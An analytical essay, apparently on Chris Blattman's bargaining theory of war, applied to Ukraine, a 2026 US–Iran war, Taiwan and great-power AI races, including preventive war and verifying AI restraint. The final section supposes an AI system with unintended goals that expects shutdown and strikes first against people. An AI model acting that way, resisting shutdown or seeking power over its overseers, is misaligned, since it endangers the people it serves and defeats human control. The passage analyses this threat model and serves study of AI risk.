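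Laboratory experiments could avoid part of this problem. An experimenter can decide whose power will grow and who knows what, then count how often volunteers choose a costly fight over a deal. The results can show that a mechanism can make people fight, but not how often it causes wars, because volunteers play for small sums, while states decide through bureaucracies, with lives at stake.

Blattman has considered a sixth reason, transaction costs. Negotiating and working out what an enemy wants both take effort, so in principle two sides could fight because reaching a deal was too much trouble. He accepts that this is logically possible but leaves it off the list because these costs are tiny compared with those of war.

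Conflicts with many players are harder to dismiss. Suppose three factions must divide 100 units, and any two can take everything from the third. If they settle on 50, 50 and 0, the excluded faction can offer one of the others 60 and keep 40. Whoever is now left out can make a better offer, so no division is stable. Blattman suggests this may be a kind of commitment problem, since the factions could keep the peace if they could bind themselves to any one split. Groups can also fragment. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, spent much of his time worrying about splinter factions that might wreck a deal. Blattman told Wiblin he had not decided whether such cases belong under the existing headings or need their own.

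Wiblin also questioned whether war should be modeled as a gamble for the whole pie. Many weak groups have almost no chance of winning but can still do harm. Blattman thinks most of the model's conclusions still hold in these cases, because a group that can hurt its opponent can demand something in return for not doing so. He sees terrorism as this kind of bargaining by the very weak.

### Ukraine

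*The Economist*, in a review quoted on the publisher's page for Blattman's book, said that all five reasons "map quite neatly" onto the war in Ukraine. This was a compliment, but if every reason fits, the fit doesn't show which of them mattered.

Blattman predicted that Russia would not invade Ukraine, on the grounds that peace is always the best bet. If fewer than one in a thousand rivalries turn violent, as he has reported, betting on peace will seldom be wrong, and one error is weak evidence against doing so. But the prediction did little to test the five reasons, because it relied on how rare war is and not on anything particular to the two countries.

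Blattman's strategic explanation of Russia's war in Ukraine, made after the fact, combines two reasons. Ukraine's army had improved greatly over eight years, and the country was investing in drones and longer-range missiles. In a few more years it might have been able to defend itself, so Russia's chance to dominate it was disappearing. Blattman doesn't think this commitment problem was enough to explain the war, because Ukraine could have submitted as Belarus did. The Ukrainians' refusal to trade away their liberty left very few deals that both sides could accept.

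Blattman's Russian colleague, who once ran one of Moscow's leading universities, rejects this account and blames misperceptions and intangible incentives in an insular circle around Vladimir Putin. Blattman grants that Putin, to protect his power, surrounded himself with second-rate people, including a defence minister with no military experience, who may have fed him bad information. But Blattman had also heard that American intelligence had formed a similar view of the military balance. If so, Putin's circle was not alone in overrating Russia's army, and honest uncertainty may explain much of the mistake.

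The pie of 100 shows why the remedies differ. Suppose Russia has a 60% chance of winning and war would cost each side 10. Ukraine would then concede at most 70. If Putin's advisers have convinced him that the chance is 85%, he will demand at least 75. Accurate information would close that gap, but a guarantee about Ukraine's future strength would not. If Putin has the odds right but fears that they will get worse, more information about today's balance would not help, and only a believable limit on Ukraine's future strength could make waiting acceptable to him.

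In 2022 Blattman outlined a possible settlement of the second kind, in which Ukraine would declare neutrality and give up long-range missiles and its hopes of joining NATO. If his colleague's diagnosis is right, Ukraine could give up a great deal under such terms and still fail to satisfy a leader who believed he could win more by fighting. Outside help may also affect the chances of a deal. Blattman calls the West's part in the war nobler than most proxy wars, but still partly a case of unchecked interests, because Ukrainians suffer most of the losses from a stand that also serves other countries.

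The length of the war in Ukraine tests the framework better than its outbreak does. Lake (2025), in *When Everyone Loses*, attributes the invasion largely to hidden resolve, because nobody could know how hard Ukrainians would fight or how much the West would help. But, like Blattman, he expects wars caused by private information to end quickly. In 1991 the United States could not tell Iraq that it planned to attack from the flank without ruining the plan, and once the ground attack revealed it, the war was over in a hundred hours. The war in Ukraine had lasted almost three years when Lake spoke.

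Uncertainty about strength and resolve can therefore help explain why the war began, but not why it lasted. Here the framework does more than sort wars, because it connects a cause with an observable pattern. However, the war's length weakens the case for only one of the five reasons. The other four (a commitment problem, an unchecked leader, a sacred principle and a persistent misperception) could each keep a war going for years.

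### The 2026 war with Iran

At the start of July 2026, the United States and Iran were trying to save a 60-day ceasefire while accusing each other of violating it. In the NPR report *If wars are so costly, why do we keep fighting them?*, Woods and Wong (2026) put the war's cost to the United States at $132 billion or more. The war had killed 13 American service members, more than 3,400 Iranians and dozens of people elsewhere in the Middle East.

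Blattman was reluctant to say much about an unfinished war, but he told NPR he thought the average war of the past 200 years had lasted less than two months and that this one fitted the pattern. That figure can't be a simple average that includes modern civil wars, because nearly a third of those in Powell's count lasted at least ten years, which puts their average above three years even if all the others had ended immediately. Blattman may have meant the typical war, or a count that includes many brief clashes between states. Woods and Wong were less inclined to call the war brief, because the Trump administration had promised a "short excursion" and that had not happened.

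The reasons are again easy to match with facts. Blattman pointed to uncertainty about Iran's strength and about whether killing its leaders would bring down the regime. Woods and Wong mentioned, as a possible private interest, that President Trump's sons own part of a drone manufacturer that might profit from war. Neither observation shows what led to the decision to fight.

In 2013, Debs and Monteiro used their theory to argue against a preventive war on Iran. Key nuclear sites were deep underground or near cities, and a limited strike would probably not end the programme and might intensify it. They also thought an Iranian bomb would change relatively little, because the United States already had few options against Iran. A critic in the Washington Monthly asked how striking a few nuclear sites could be too costly if invading and occupying Iraq was not.

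If preventing an Iranian bomb was a main aim in 2026, American leaders must have weighed the costs differently from Debs and Monteiro. A strict rationalist could say that the leaders expected a less costly war or feared an Iranian bomb more. Someone who favours misperception as an explanation could say that they underestimated the costs of war, as in 2003. Both accounts are consistent with the outbreak of war, and choosing between them would require records of what the leaders expected beforehand and what evidence they had for it.

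## Great-power rivalry and the race to build powerful AI

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Blattman whether wars between great powers have different causes from smaller wars. Blattman thought the same five reasons apply but are much harder to remedy. Medellín's crime bosses can make two gangs negotiate, and a government can do the same with rival groups inside its borders, but no one has that power over the United States and China. Even an American president, he said, would struggle to change the structure of the UN Security Council.

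Great powers have some advantages in avoiding and ending wars. Wiblin pointed out that ending a civil war usually means asking at least one side to disarm, which leaves it at the other's mercy, whereas great powers can stop fighting and keep their armies. He also suggested that satellites and spies leave them less to bluff about. Blattman accepted the first point but only part of the second, because leaders who can count another country's aircraft carriers may still misunderstand its politics. For example, he had heard that Putin's circle believed talk of a coming American civil war.

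### What could restrain great powers

Blattman thinks a neutral third power could help by threatening to sanction whichever side attacks first, or by mediating, as Israel and Turkey tried to do between Russia and Ukraine in 2022. Binding rules could also help if they punished every invader, not just the West's enemies. He considers the International Criminal Court a promising example, although the United States has refused to join. He favours internationally monitored arms treaties and faster communication between leaders to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

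He also wants the American and Chinese economies to stay entangled. But trade can make one side vulnerable. In the standard example of a pie of 100, both sides prefer peace if A's share is between 50 and 70. If A comes to depend on B's exports and would lose 20 in a war instead of 10, the range widens to between 40 and 70. War is less likely, but the added deals all give A less than 50. If B depends on A just as much, the range runs from 40 to 80, and the added deals favor neither side overall.

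Blattman finds great-power wars the hardest to prevent because almost anything one rival does for peace also changes how much each can demand. Wiblin gave the example of a US president known to be very reluctant to fight. Rivals might push further until the risk of war was back where it started and America had a worse deal.

### Taiwan

In April 2022 Blattman described China as relatively stable because many people and institutions shared power there, but Xi Jinping's attempt to concentrate that power worried him more than any other change in the world. That October, in the title of a blog post on the prospects for war with China, he wrote that he saw "a serious chance of World War III in the next decade".

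The post argues that as China grows stronger, Taiwan's de facto independence will eventually fall outside the range of deals that Beijing prefers to war. This shift in power calls for a new bargain, and Blattman gives three reasons why China and Taiwan may not reach one. Both may be unwilling to compromise on their principles about democracy and one-party rule. China's crackdown in Hong Kong damaged its reputation for keeping agreements. And Xi has become more isolated and faces fewer checks.

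The first two reasons make a deal over Taiwan unusually hard, but the power shift doesn't clearly point to an early war. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks, while a rising state can usually get more by waiting. China would have a reason to hurry if its leaders thought their advantage was about to peak or that Taiwan was becoming permanently separate.

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, introduced five papers on Taiwan whose authors all thought China was firmly committed to unification but disagreed about how urgent Beijing considers it (Brookings 2026). Some expected China to keep wearing down Taiwan's will to resist, and others thought it was preparing to seize the island by force. Another Brookings (2026) paper argues that neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to fight the other to change the status quo, and that both are engaged in "a long-term contest of coercive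 bargaining". Blattman's theory allows for either outcome. The disagreement is mostly about China's resolve, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a new great-power war in roughly the next 30 years at about one in three. Most such wars would probably be smaller than World War II, but AI could increase the speed and scale of the fighting.

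### Arming without fighting

Bargaining theory expects rivals to avoid war most of the time but still spend money preparing for it. Wiblin estimated that the world spends 3% or 4% of its income on armed forces that are almost never at war. Blattman called arming "the big inefficient thing that does happen", because rivals seldom find a reliable way to hold each other to disarming.

Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, are dividing a pie of 100, and either can raise its chance of winning a war by ten percentage points by spending 5 on weapons. If only A arms, it can expect a share about 10 larger, which is more than it spent. B has the same incentive. Once both have armed, their chances are even again and each is 5 poorer. Either would lose by disarming alone, but war is no more attractive than before.

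A race to build powerful AI is more like arming than fighting. Blattman told Wiblin that new technology, like better weapons, mainly shifts bargaining power, though he agreed that it can also add uncertainty. They mentioned AI only in passing. Other writers have since argued that an AI race differs from ordinary arming because the technology could cause a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers for a state that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, or humanity may lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than people.

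### Two models of the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that states won't slow down, however bad the possible disaster, if the race is already under way and the disaster would hurt everyone equally.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the first state to deploy powerful AI gains 100 and the other gets nothing. Whoever deploys it, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs each state 1,000. Deploying first is worth 85 − 150 = −65 on average, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −150. Both are terrible, but going first is better by 85. If the catastrophe cost 10,000 instead, the two values would be −1,415 and −1,500, and going first would still be better by 85. In general, with a prize V, a risk r and a catastrophe that costs each state D, the advantage of going first is

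[(1 − r)V − rD] − [−rD] = (1 − r)V.

The size of the catastrophe, D, drops out of the calculation, so it doesn't affect the decision. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. In this example, the region begins once D exceeds about 567, and greater danger only takes the states further into it. Tan also expects that smaller AI disasters would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

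*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, each of two states can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make the technology safe. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning the prize safely. With a prize of 100, as in the example above, that chance is worth 50. A state that races while the other pauses can expect 85 minus 15% of the loss from a catastrophe. If that loss is 1,000, racing is worth −65, so neither state wants to break the pause. The pause is stable whenever the loss would be more than about 233.

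The two states still have to trust each other. If one races, the other expects −150 from pausing and 42.5 − 150 = −107.5 from racing, so it races too. Roussel and colleagues call this "Trust", because both sides prefer a mutual pause but fear being the only one to pause. When a catastrophe would do less harm, racing is the only stable outcome, especially if the two states are nearly level. A state that is well ahead may pause while the weaker one gambles on catching up.

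The two models differ in whether a state's restraint can reduce the danger. Tan assumes that the rival will keep accelerating regardless, so a state that waits faces the same risk and also loses the prize. Roussel and colleagues allow the rival to pause too. Tan accepts that timing matters, and contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

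Which model fits better therefore depends on how committed the states already are. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll is weak evidence of what governments will do, since leaders may value winning more than their voters do.

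Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for twice the cost of a catastrophe to one player, because both players would suffer it. The other is to share the prize. If the winner in the example had to give the loser half, going first would bring no advantage. A government could impose such rules on companies, but great powers would have to enforce them against each other. Sharing would then run into Fearon's commitment problem, because a state that had just won an overwhelming lead would have little reason to share it.

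### Preventive war over AI

A state that is losing such a race might also attack before its rival wins. Powerful AI could give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure its aims against all rivals and keep that position. A rival that expected such a large shift in power would have a motive for preventive war.

Estimates of this danger vary widely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Dan Hendrycks and co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and co-authors at the low end. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that AI might locate a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to act while it still had one. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to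 use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, to sabotage any project that threatens to give one state dominance.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive attack is likely, mainly because the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They support this point with a 2025 paper on preventive attack that Burdette and Hiwot Demelash wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. It is hard to imagine either country starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. An attack might also fail to end the rival's programme. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, although that reason for doubt is weaker now that an American president talks about AI as a race to win.

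These are good reasons to think a deliberate war is unlikely, but Rendall and colleagues don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could turn a crisis there into a war. A state also risks much less by sabotage than by invasion. In Debs and Monteiro's account of preventive war, leaders are willing to act on weaker evidence when they expect to lose less by acting. Those who order a cyberattack may also underestimate the chance of retaliation.

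Uncertainty could also lead to war. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but their estimates of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two states could each believe they were ahead. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

Fearon doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Patell and Guest also say it is not at all clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, since its holder would have to reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level. But a rival decides whether to attack based on what it believes, so the danger of preventive war remains if Chinese leaders disagree with Fearon, even if he is right.

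### Could the United States promise restraint?

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could earn some of that trust. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as a credible commitment not to do so.

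A rival may not need to trust the United States completely to hold off from attacking. Suppose a rival would lose 50 units by attacking American AI projects and 100 by being trampled. It thinks there is a 90% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 90% chance that the United States will get one if so, and an 80% chance that the United States would then trample its rivals. The expected loss from waiting is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 100, or about 65, which is more than 50, so the rival attacks. If American promises lower the 80% to 50%, the expected loss falls to about 41 and the rival waits. Weaker reassurance may be enough if the rival is less sure that a decisive advantage is possible.

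Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to a credible promise. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once the country dominates the world. Its reputation abroad, for example, would matter much less if it no longer needed other countries' cooperation. The type-shift problem is that American intentions may change, whereas most models of signalling assume that a state's intentions stay fixed. Voters may choose new leaders, or the prospect of so much power may change the leaders already in office.

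Costly signals therefore work less well than they do in Fearon's account of crises. If avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to a peaceful United States, an aggressive one would gain that 50 plus the chance to dominate its rivals later. It would spend at least as much to seem peaceful, so spending money up front cannot show which type it is. Public promises are better in principle because breaking them is penalized, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. They see more potential in placing assets in escrow, which the United States would lose only if it broke its word. The assets would have to be worth more than world dominance, and that may be impossible.

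A foreclosure guarantee would go further by making it very difficult or impossible to trample anyone. American developers might build AI systems that could not do what trampling requires, such as design new superweapons, or that refused to do it even when the government asked. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably. And a system with no obviously dangerous abilities could still help invent technologies with military uses or build a successor without the restrictions.

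Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, including diplomacy and written commitments to national sovereignty in the documents that define how AI systems should behave. They don't claim this is the best way to prevent war. Their argument that these measures would serve American interests depends on valuing a lower risk of war more than the bargaining power that comes from being able to threaten other countries' survival.

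### Checking the promise

Even a sincere guarantee would reassure a rival only if the rival could check it. Patell and Guest say the rival would have to verify that the AI systems it knows about are safe and that there are no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large numbers of chips across the United States. Inspectors would also need to learn about American systems without learning how to build them. The monitored treaties that Blattman recommends for nuclear weapons would therefore be much harder to apply to AI.

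Rivals would also have to agree on what to measure. Suppose they promised to limit the ability of their AI systems and judged this by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If one rival could make its models much more capable while keeping their perplexity within the limit, the others could put little trust in the score. Each would then have a reason to race in case the others were cheating, even if all preferred to keep to the limit. A measure that was harder to game could make the same agreement possible.

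### Bargaining between people and AI systems

Rendall and colleagues extend the argument to conflict between people and AI, drawing partly on Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war?* People might fear that an AI system with goals they never intended would soon become too powerful to control, and the system might predict that they would try to shut it down. Each could have an incentive to strike first, even if both would do better by cooperating. This combines a power shift with Fearon's problem of the two gunslingers, and neither side would have an obvious way to make credible promises. The comparison assumes that the system has goals a settlement could satisfy, and people may not know what those goals are.
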